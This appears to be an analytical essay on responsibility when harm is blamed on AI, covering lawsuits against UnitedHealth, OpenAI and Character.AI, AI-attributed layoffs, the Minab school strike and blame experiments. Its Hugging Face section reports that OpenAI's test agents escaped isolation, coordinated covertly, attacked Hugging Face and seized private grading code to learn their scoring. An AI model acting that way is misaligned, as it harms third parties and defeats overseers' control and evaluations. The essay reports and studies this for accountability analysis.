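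Since then the two sides have mostly fought about documents and procedure. UnitedHealth has reserved the right to argue that federal Medicare law overrides every claim, that patients should have completed the official appeals first, and that they sued the wrong party (*Joint Status Report*, 2025). It asked the judge to limit discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, and he refused. In February 2026 it filed a 50-page brief against producing more documents, but lost much of that argument. In March the judge ordered it to disclose internal records on whether the technology was designed to override doctors' clinical judgement, Law360 reports. In August the plaintiffs complained that UnitedHealth was trying to add a new defence only weeks before expert evidence was due. The company's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) followed on 4 September.

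Nearly three years after the suit began, no court had decided whether UnitedHealth did anything wrong. The patients were already old and ill when it was filed. In July 2026 the lawyers asked to replace one plaintiff, William Hull, with the executors of his estate, and five of the eight plaintiffs now named are the estates of people who have died. A wealthy defendant, a complicated federal programme and records that only one side holds have slowed the case, as they often do in American litigation. The secrecy matters most, because without the records outsiders cannot tell whether staff were free to disagree with the tool.

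### Eight states against OpenAI

Lawsuits over chatbots are the first of these cases in which warnings of catastrophe clearly appear, and the warnings come from the plaintiffs.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and keep talking. According to the suits, ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. The states say that OpenAI could have foreseen this and misled the public about its safety testing. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Because the states chose consumer law, the suits concern what OpenAI designed, sold and said about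 its product, which makes it fairly easy to identify who acted.

Idaho's complaint lists lost loved ones, cyberattacks "and now a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the results of OpenAI's alleged recklessness, as quoted in Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). At least one state has therefore included both a teenager's suicidality and a threat to civilisation in the same complaint, and its lawyers evidently did not think that either would distract from the other. Some of the states suing OpenAI also want courts to restrict self-improving models unless the models can be shown to align with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

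They may be wrong. A judge can apply consumer law to a false statement about safety testing much more easily than to a model that does not exist yet, and OpenAI's lawyers will probably attack the weakest demand first. It is also unclear whether fear of catastrophe prompted the suits or only made their language more dramatic. Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, alleging that the company concealed serious risks while marketing ChatGPT aggressively. State lawyers also have long experience with such cases against social media companies, and in August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

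OpenAI said it had "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It had released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, possibly after every incident in the complaints. In October, Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. OpenAI also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). This does not answer questions about what OpenAI did last year, though it may be a sensible way to make policy.

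OpenAI has not blamed ChatGPT in these statements. In its court reply to an earlier private case, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, the company blamed his "misuse" of the product. Cooper and colleagues noticed the same tactic in Tesla's response to Autopilot accidents, and a company can use it without anyone believing that its software has a mind.

### What remains of Character.AI

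Character.AI let people talk to chatbots that imitated celebrities and fictional characters, or that users had made up themselves. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and other families also sued. The company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but in May 2025 a judge declined to accept this at such an early stage of the case. The company later stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders, agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others before any jury heard them (Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

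Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. It blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The costs alone would probably have been enough to bankrupt it. The company was spending $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, and by August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Other AI companies, however, have survived losses by raising more money.

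A Chapter 11 bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation, though state regulators can usually continue to enforce the law. Injured users join the company's other creditors, and are normally paid only after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy itself. Character.AI is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), so users must seek payment from the sale proceeds rather than from whoever runs the chatbots next.

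There is not much money. On 2 December, Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.ai's technology (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The News International reported that only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash (*Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*, 2026). The company lists more than 200 creditors. A hearing on both sales was due on 7 and 8 December.

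Character.AI's buyer has tried to avoid liability for earlier harms. Its contract of 16 November required the court to find that it had no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closed (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026). Character.AI's promises in the contract about minors, age checks and its dealings with regulators expire when the sale closes, and the buyer did not commit to any safety rules after that. Dozens of attorneys general had already told the court that any sale must deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The company says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s.

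Because the founders and Google are not bankrupt, a family with a new claim might do better to sue them, but it would have to prove that they were also responsible. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology in a deal that returned the founders to Google. Much of the company's value had therefore gone to investors and staff before the first family went to court. An insurance requirement would have helped these families more than greater attention to present harms.

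### Who explains a job cut?

UnitedHealth plays down what its software did, but employers who cut jobs often have an incentive to overstate AI's role, because "we are adopting AI" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people". In the United States they can usually give whatever reason they like, since no court or agency requires a private company to show that its redundancies made business sense.

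American employers gave AI as the reason for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts such announcements. That is less than 5 per cent, and far fewer than the nearly 300,000 attributed to DOGE. The count relies on the reasons employers give, which can change. In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce. In October Amazon cut 14,000 office jobs and described AI as transformative in an accompanying memo. Days later Jassy said the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now", and attributed them to culture.

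New York State offers a rare chance to compare what employers say in public with what they tell the government. Since March 2025, companies there that give the legally required notice of mass layoffs have had to state whether automation was a reason. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none of about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had ticked the box. Probably some of the layoffs were not caused by AI, and some companies that mention AI to investors were unwilling to report it to the state, but the form alone can't show how often each happened.

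Surveys of executives suggest that companies are cutting jobs in anticipation of what AI will do. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan reported on about 1,000 executives in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential, Not Its Performance* (Harvard Business Review, January 2026). About 60 per cent said they had already reduced staff in expectation of AI's effects, but only 2 per cent had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. *Firm Data on AI*, a larger survey by economists in four countries released the following month, found that more than 80 per cent of firms had seen no effect of AI on either employment or productivity in the previous three years. The results are hard to reconcile, unless the first survey reached companies unusually keen on AI. Both surveys predate the models employers now use, so the share of cuts actually due to AI may have risen since.

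Here, talk about AI's future plausibly helps a deployer avoid explaining itself, as the consent claim predicts. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. An employer who cuts jobs after such a forecast can present a cost-cutting decision as inevitable. But the forecast is about unemployment, not extinction, and a manager can use hopeful talk about productivity in the same way. Nobody has shown that workers or investors objected less because of either kind of talk.

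AI was sometimes more than an excuse, though. The strongest evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records covering millions of American workers. After late 2022, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Older people in the same occupations saw no similar fall. The economists compared jobs within the same firms, so a company's general troubles cannot easily explain the difference, and the pattern remained when they excluded technology companies. Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic may still explain part of it. An employer can also cause such a decline just by not hiring graduates, which does not require it to announce layoffs or give a reason.

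The Commonwealth Bank of Australia had to explain its decision to cut 45 call-centre jobs. In July 2025 it told the workers that it no longer needed them because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Their union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to cope. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. In August the bank admitted that the jobs were not redundant, apologised, and let the workers keep them.

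## When AI was blamed in 2026, who had made the decisions?

In 2026, people blamed AI systems for two events much graver than the Commonwealth Bank case, in which nobody accused the voice bot of acting on its own. On 28 February, American missiles killed well over a hundred people, most of them children, at a school in southern Iran, and many people asked whether a chatbot had picked the target. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. If talk of autonomous machines protects the organisations that deploy them from blame, it should have done so in these two cases.

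### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on the morning of 28 February, and one of the first places the Americans hit was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in the town of Minab. The school, which had its own website, stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had once been inside the base's perimeter. An Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times found that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016.

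Counts of the dead vary. In March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives at least 157 deaths, including 120 pupils and 26 staff. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 13 July gives 175 or more, about 120 of them children, and Kevin Baker's essay in Artificial Bureaucracy gives 175 to 180.

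Reports of Iran's own figure differ. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) gives it as at least 168 people, and Kreuder's *Dodging Blame* (2026) as 168 people, about 110 of them children. But KEYT reports that Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. Someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children, or the Iranian count may have changed. The senators wrote that if the reported toll is right, this is the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

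President Trump at first blamed Iran. He later said he wasn't certain who was responsible, and then said he would accept the results of the Pentagon's investigation, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. By 11 March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had worked out the target's coordinates from old data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied.

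### Why people suspected Claude

The suspicion fell on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, partly because it was already in the news. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) points to reports that American forces had used Claude when they captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) recounts that the department responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". The strike came days after the quarrel.

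It was reasonable to ask whether AI had played a part. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools", but did not name them. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were checking whether AI models had contributed to the mistake, and outlets such as Futurism repeated this alongside the news that Claude worked with the military's targeting software.

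Baker thinks the question was almost entirely irrelevant and that the software that mattered was the Maven Smart System. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to sort through drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google worked on it until 2018, when more than 4,000 employees signed a protest letter and the company gave up the contract. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over and spent years turning Maven into a system for planning strikes.

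Maven shows satellite images, intercepted signals and other data on one screen, where operators previously used eight or nine programs. An operator can turn a point on the map into a proposed target with three clicks. The target then moves through a series of columns, one for each stage of approval. The software ranks the available weapons, an officer chooses one, and the package goes to another officer for approval or straight to execution, depending on who is using the system.

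The AI that finds objects in satellite images for Maven is older than today's chatbots and works differently. According to Baker, Palantir added language models such as Claude only in late 2024, to summarise documents and answer operators' questions. He notes that the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI within hours of cutting off Anthropic, which suggests that one language model could easily replace another.

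To explain why everyone argued about the chatbot anyway, Baker draws on *The Charisma Machine*, Morgan Ames's 2019 book about the One Laptop per Child programme. Ames describes "charismatic" technologies, which draw attention, resources and attribution towards themselves and away from everything around them. Baker prefers this idea to hype because critics can suppose that only enthusiasts are prone to hype, whereas a charismatic technology draws critics' attention too. Someone who worried that Claude had hallucinated a military base and someone who worried that it was not properly aligned with human values were both asking about Claude. Meanwhile, Baker argues, people neglected to ask who had authorised the war, since Congress had not, and whether the strike was a war crime.

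This resembles the distraction claim, except that the distraction was a chatbot already in use, not a future superintelligence. Baker also blames some of the vocabulary of AI safety and of its opponents, listing "alignment" and "stochastic parrots" among the terms that limited what people could say.

Baker exaggerates how complete the distraction was. He writes that "Nobody was arguing about Maven", but more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. By then, less than two weeks after the strike, newspapers had also reported the outdated data. Reporters evidently asked about both Claude and the database in the same week. Public attention may still have gone mostly to Claude, but Baker doesn't measure it.

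Accounts also differ on how much the language models did. Officials told the Times that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that Grok, a rival model from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 targets that American forces attacked in the first 96 hours. If these reports are right, Baker is wrong to treat language models as marginal to the campaign. They could still have been marginal at Minab, because the building had been on a target list for years before anyone connected a language model to Maven.

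### Seventy-two seconds

Baker's explanation has two parts, and the first is an outdated database entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency had classified the building as a military facility and had not updated the entry since at least 2013. The school appeared in Iranian business listings and on Google Maps, but the strike's planners received a file that described a naval facility and looked like every other file in the queue.

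The second part is speed. Between 2020 and 2025 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps tested Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, to find out how quickly a small team could go from detecting a target to deciding what to do about it. A team of twenty using Maven got through as much work as the roughly 2,000 people who had worked on targeting in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Corps used as its benchmark. The Army's aim by 2024 was to make a thousand targeting decisions an hour.

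A thousand decisions an hour is one every 3.6 seconds. If twenty people share them equally, each person has 72 seconds per decision. A person might manage a web search in that time, but nobody can investigate the history of a building. If a second member of the team has to check every decision, the average falls to 36 seconds for each decision or check. At the same rate, the 2,000 people of 2003 would have had two hours per decision, so cutting the staff matters as much as speeding up the work.

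That calculation is based on an ambition, however, and nobody has shown that anyone worked at that rate in the Iran war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. If twenty people had worked around the clock on those targets alone, each target would have had nearly 29 minutes of one person's time. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the number of people involved isn't public and staff also had to consider targets that nobody struck.

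Former military officials told Albergotti that the base would have been a "deliberate target", chosen in advance and kept on a list that Central Command has compiled over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewers would have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If so, the mistake did not begin with an operator who had 72 seconds, because analysts had already had at least a decade to notice the school.

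Speed could still have mattered at the last stage, when a slower review might have caught the old error. Woodcock and Dorsey, who make this argument more carefully than Baker, think AI probably did not create the faulty intelligence, but helped turn it into a strike faster and left people less time to check it. A wrong entry in a neglected database does harm only when somebody acts on it, so neglect is far more dangerous when software lets a military act on thousands of entries in a few days.

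Baker gives an example of fast mistakes made without Maven. Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's targeting of Iraqi leaders in 2003, recommended fifty strikes on them. The bombs landed accurately, but none killed the person it was meant for. This supports Baker's view that the problem is in the process and predates the current technology. It also makes it harder to say how much Maven added to the problem.

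### The report the Pentagon has not published

More has come out since Baker wrote in March, nearly all of it through leaks. In September, Bloomberg described an internal Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, summarises Bloomberg's report. According to Erfan, the review lists outdated intelligence and cuts to staff who protect civilians as causes, along with overreliance on AI, although the headline mentions only AI.

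An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main database, so the people choosing targets never saw it. Woodcock and Dorsey describe a documentary in which a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst says the agency's rules required staff to re-examine developed targets every three to five years. He says that analysts repeatedly warned their superiors that the files were out of date, and that the superiors considered this acceptable.

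Decisions about staff came later. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian deaths and went on to hire about 166 people to carry it out. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a priority. According to Bloomberg's sources, the team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm looked at the Minab site before the strike.

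The leaks conflict over what the software did. Bloomberg's sources said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and that it did not. But three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different program, or if they appeared so often that people stopped reading them.

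Who would have to answer depends on which account is right. If the software gave a warning, somebody chose to ignore it, and if it gave none, somebody let officers rely on a check that did not exist. Crootof recalls that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after the ship's computer labelled it a fighter. Other data in front of the crew contradicted the label. The military has known for almost forty years that people tend to trust a screen, so it can plan for it.

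Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But after the strike it added functions to Maven that look for inaccuracies human reviewers have missed. Baker complains that talk of an "AI error" makes the deaths sound like something a better algorithm could have prevented. Perhaps one could have. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can compare many satellite pictures and search public records quickly. Even then, someone would have had to decide to buy that function and to stop a strike when it flagged a possible error.

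As of early December, the Pentagon appears not to have published any findings from its review of the strike. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, KEYT reports, and an official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the organisation. At the start of July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame or released any findings. In September a Pentagon spokesperson said the strike was still under investigation, although officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

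### Did blaming AI protect the Pentagon?

Baker concludes that calling the strike an "AI problem" gives the people responsible "a place to hide". He means whoever decided to speed up targeting and treat deliberation as delay, and the members of Congress who have not stopped the war. The published evidence supports most of his list of human decisions and adds to it. Someone at the Defense Intelligence Agency tolerated the old files, and Hegseth's department cut the staff who might have questioned them.

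But the Pentagon has hardly blamed AI for the strike. Its officials told the Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. Cooper said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The president blamed Iran, and the department has since relied on secrecy.

The blame on AI came mostly from other people, and sometimes appeared only in a headline. In Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI, but the article describes years of neglect and the staff cuts. In O'Connor's, AI "betrayed" the war, but the former officials he quotes say the systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do. One of them, Steven Feldstein, thinks leaders confused the speed and number of strikes with military success. Someone who read only the headlines would get the impression Baker is worried about.

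The Pentagon may not need to blame AI for its mistakes. Crootof describes two earlier ones in Afghanistan. When an American strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people in 2015, the government called it a "tragic incident". It called a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, a "tragic mistake". She explains that a war crime requires somebody to have acted wilfully, and that neither American nor international law gives the victims of an accident a right to compensation. An official who admits to human error in war therefore risks very little.

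Woodcock and Dorsey think the law may be stricter in this case. It requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and if commanders knew or should have known that the files were unreliable, the strike may have been unlawful. They suspect that AI could protect commanders in a less obvious way, without anyone blaming it. Lawyers judge a commander by what was reasonable in the circumstances. If attacking a thousand targets a day becomes normal, the few minutes of checking possible at that pace may come to seem reasonable too.

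Kreuder, a philosopher, worries that AI widens what theorists of war call the accountability gap, which is closely related to Matthias's responsibility gap. He admits that his account of AI's part in the strike is speculation. He suggests that the officers who approved it may have had little time to question the software, and that its makers may not have foreseen how the military would use it. Those are real difficulties for punishing one person, but less of an obstacle to explaining what went wrong. Investigators seem to have traced the error as far back as a note that an analyst wrote in 2019, though Congress does not have the report.

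In their July letter, the senators asked for the complete, unredacted investigation. But the Democrats who wrote such letters were in the minority and could not force the department to reply. They take control of both houses in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects the new Congress to hold hearings and issue subpoenas on AI. A hearing only about AI would miss much of what went wrong at Minab.

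### The break-in at Hugging Face

An investigator could explain most of what happened at Minab without mentioning Claude, but any explanation of the events at Hugging Face has to include the AI agents.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation to test what its agents could do to computer systems. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, more than stealing the answers.

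OpenAI was also a victim. *AI #195* (November 2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's account of 19 July, when five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted any of this, but the account hardly suggests that the company was in control.

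Luccioni and LaCroix, who see panic about AI as useful to the companies that build it, regard the affair as an ordinary failure of corporate security. In their view, talk of "rogue" and "autonomous" agents made the failure look like "unpredictable behavioural quirks". They call this AI exceptionalism, the habit of treating AI as so new that the usual rules cannot apply to it. They want investigators to treat the company like any other whose product got out and damaged someone else's property, and to ask, for example, whether it followed good security practice and complied with the law.

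Luccioni and LaCroix are right that people at OpenAI made the important choices. Someone decided to run more than a thousand agents at once in a hacking test, and someone decided how to isolate them and how closely to monitor them. People are still responsible for those decisions even though the agents then did something unexpected. But Luccioni and LaCroix say little about who used the agents' autonomy as an excuse, or whether anyone accepted it. Their summary of the event is also oddly mild. They write that the agents "accessed the Internet in order to examine datasets", which leaves out the attack.

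OpenAI's description of the break-in as a "warning shot" is better evidence for their suspicion. Someone who hears a warning shot is usually not the person who fired it, so the phrase presents OpenAI as having received a warning rather than having caused the danger. It also implies that the break-in matters mainly for what it reveals about future AI, while Hugging Face might be more interested in what OpenAI did in July. This is the clearest instance in either case of talk about AI's future competing with an account of what has already happened.

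Yet the phrase is also awkward for OpenAI. By using it, the company admitted that the break-in was serious rather than calling it a technical fault. OpenAI will also find it very difficult to claim surprise if something similar happens again, because it has publicly acknowledged a warning.

### Does it excuse OpenAI that the agents did it?

If a farmer's bull breaks through a fence, the farmer can truthfully say that the bull did it. His neighbour will agree, but will ask whether the fence was good enough. To judge that, they will both need to know how strong the bull is and whether it has escaped before.

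The agents' conduct is relevant to OpenAI's responsibility in the same way. A regulator that followed Luccioni and LaCroix strictly and treated the break-in as a routine security lapse might require stronger barriers of the usual kind and test them against one agent at a time. METR's findings suggest that this could miss the danger, because hundreds of agents acted together and some built on what others had achieved. A regulator needs to know this to define adequate isolation. It also needs to know what the agents were trying to do, since agents that try to find out how they are scored may cause trouble in any test with a hidden score, even one unrelated to hacking.

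We can describe an agent's behaviour in this way without blaming the agent, because the description establishes what caused the harm, not who must answer for it. When a company moves from "we did not intend this" to "nobody could have prevented it", it needs separate evidence for the second claim. OpenAI has a weaker claim to surprise than the manufacturer of Matthias's lift, since it was deliberately testing agents for their ability to attack computer systems and presumably isolated them because they might do so.

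California has made foreseeability the centre of its case. It sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. To prove this, the state will probably want to know what earlier agents had done in tests, what OpenAI's staff had said about it, and how long the company took to notice the message board. The more evidence there is that such agents behave like this, the worse it looks for a company that ran so many of them behind a barrier that failed. (California law also already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously.)

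METR could not have done the court's work. Its report covers the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. In Bovens's terms, METR can examine and judge, but it has no power to punish anyone, so the possibility of consequences has to come from elsewhere. A court can order OpenAI to hand over the internal messages in which people discussed the risks, though the court may need expertise like METR's to understand them.

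By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). Both companies had disclosed escapes of this kind. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

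Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power here, because the EU's law on AI exempts research. If that argument succeeds, it may protect OpenAI better than any talk of rogue agents, though it wouldn't change the harm the break-in did to Hugging Face. The argument depends only on how the law classifies a test of something that was not yet a product, not on whether the agents have minds or are impossible to predict.

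The appeal to autonomy has not so far kept OpenAI from being sued. Luccioni and LaCroix complained that nobody was examining the break-in under the familiar rules, but California's suit, filed in the month their paper appeared, does roughly that. A judge may still accept that the agents' behaviour was too strange to foresee. Officials may also have acted only because the agents were so alarming, and might have ignored a more ordinary security failure at the same company. If so, the language that Luccioni and LaCroix object to helped bring OpenAI to court.

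The relatives of those who died in Minab are in a worse position. They cannot count on a state attorney general to sue for them, and, as Crootof explains, the law offers no compensation for accidents in war. They are waiting for a report that investigators sent to Central Command in April.

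## Do people blame a company less when its AI seems to have a mind?

Psychologists can test on a small scale whether the way an AI is described changes whom people blame. They write a short story, called a vignette, in which an AI causes harm, then vary how they describe the AI and ask readers who is to blame. Nobody can rerun the break-in at Hugging Face this way to see whether people would have judged OpenAI more harshly if the press release had described faulty software instead of agents.

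Most of these experiments concern anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities such as beliefs or feelings to nonhuman things. Ordinary grammar may encourage it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" already presents the program as a speaker.

### An AI called Tony

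When Stanford Medical Center distributed Covid vaccines in 2020, only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians received doses, although some administrators and people working remotely were on the list. The hospital's leaders apologised and attributed the mistake to "very complex algorithms". Some protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks".

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether people who see a mind in an AI blame the humans around it less. In the first of three studies, 180 participants each read three stories from a set of five, including one about a photo service that labelled Black people as gorillas. They rated how far the AI could plan, intend and feel on a seven-point scale, then divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among four parties. On average, they assigned 8 per cent to the AI, 40 to the programmer, 35 to the company and 17 to the government.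 Each extra point in the mind rating was associated with a share 3.8 percentage points higher for the AI and about 3 points lower for the company.

Everyone in that study read the same descriptions, so it shows only a correlation between seeing a mind in the AI and blaming the company less. Seeing a mind may lead people to excuse the company, but wanting to excuse it may also make a mind seem more plausible.

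The second study was an experiment with 163 participants. Half read about a plain "AI-powered program" that had either put medical workers in the wrong order for vaccines or censored important news. The other half read about an AI with a personality. The vaccine program, for example, was described as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and liked hiking, coffee and *Star Wars*. The added personality raised the average rating of the AI's mind only from 2.3 to 3.0 out of 7. This time participants rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7. Blame on the AI rose from 2.4 to 3.0, but blame on the company did not fall. It went from 5.6 to 6.0, a rise that could be due to chance.

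In the third study, Joo went back to having participants divide 100 points. The 101 participants read about a video company whose AI had shown violent clips to a three-year-old. In one version, the AI was Tony, a "fun-loving guy" who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions. The story also described what everyone else had done, because the earlier stories had only described the AI's actions.

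| Party | Share with a plain AI | Share with "Tony" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 5.8 | 10.2 | +4.4 |
| The company's AI management team | 31.0 | 30.1 | −0.9 |
| The programmer | 22.5 | 25.4 | +2.8 |
| The company | 29.5 | 23.2 | −6.3 |
| The government | 11.2 | 11.1 | −0.1 |

This is the paper's best evidence that a human-like description protects a company, but it is weak, partly because participants had to divide a fixed 100 points of blame. Suppose a participant gives the company all 100 points, then learns that the AI knew what it was doing. She decides that the AI deserves some blame too, but thinks no better of the company. On separate scales, she could leave the company at 7 and raise the AI from 1 to 3. With 100 points to divide, she can only blame the AI by taking points from the company, so the company's score falls even though her view of it hasn't changed.

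Because the total blame is fixed, any blame given to the AI must be taken from someone else, but not necessarily from the company. Joo suggests that companies escape blame more easily than programmers because companies are complicated and opaque, whereas a programmer clearly made the AI. That may be right, but the AI management team belonged to the same company and its share of the blame barely fell. Together, the company and the team still received 53 per cent of the blame when the AI was Tony, down from 60 per cent.

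The statistics are also borderline. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the description had no effect, and researchers usually want it below .05. Joo reports .04 for the rise in blame on the AI and .045 for the fall in blame on the company, but both are one-tailed, so they count only differences in the expected direction. Counting both directions would roughly double them, to about .08 and .09. A one-tailed test is defensible for the AI, since Joo had predicted that blame on it would rise. It is harder to defend for the company, because Joo had originally predicted that blame on someone else would fall without specifying whom, although the first study had since pointed to the company.

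In all three studies, participants blamed the company much more than the AI. Joo calls the results an initial sign that companies could use AI as a scapegoat.

### Agent or tool?

An experiment about art suggests that fixed totals cannot explain every loss of blame. In 2018 Christie's advertised a portrait, *Edmond de Belamy*, as "not the product of a human mind" and sold it for $432,500. Obvious, a Paris collective, had selected, printed and sold the picture. The collective had apparently used lightly adapted code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer, who received none of the money.

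*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) compared responses to two similar stories. One described the AI as a tool that an artist used, and the other described it as an artist itself. Readers of the second story held the AI more responsible and the human artist less so. They also held the technologist who had written the learning algorithm more responsible. When participants distributed about $400,000 in rewards or fines among the humans, the artist's share again fell and the technologist's rose. The responsibility ratings, unlike the money, seem not to have had a fixed total, so the artist's rating probably didn't fall just because the others rose.

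The artist was in effect the deployer, and the technologist the developer. If the result carries over to the imaginary benefits office, calling its scoring program an agent would shift some blame from the office to the software company. Joo's programmer also received slightly more blame when the AI was presented as Tony, though that may have been chance. A vendor therefore has less to gain from such talk than its customers do.

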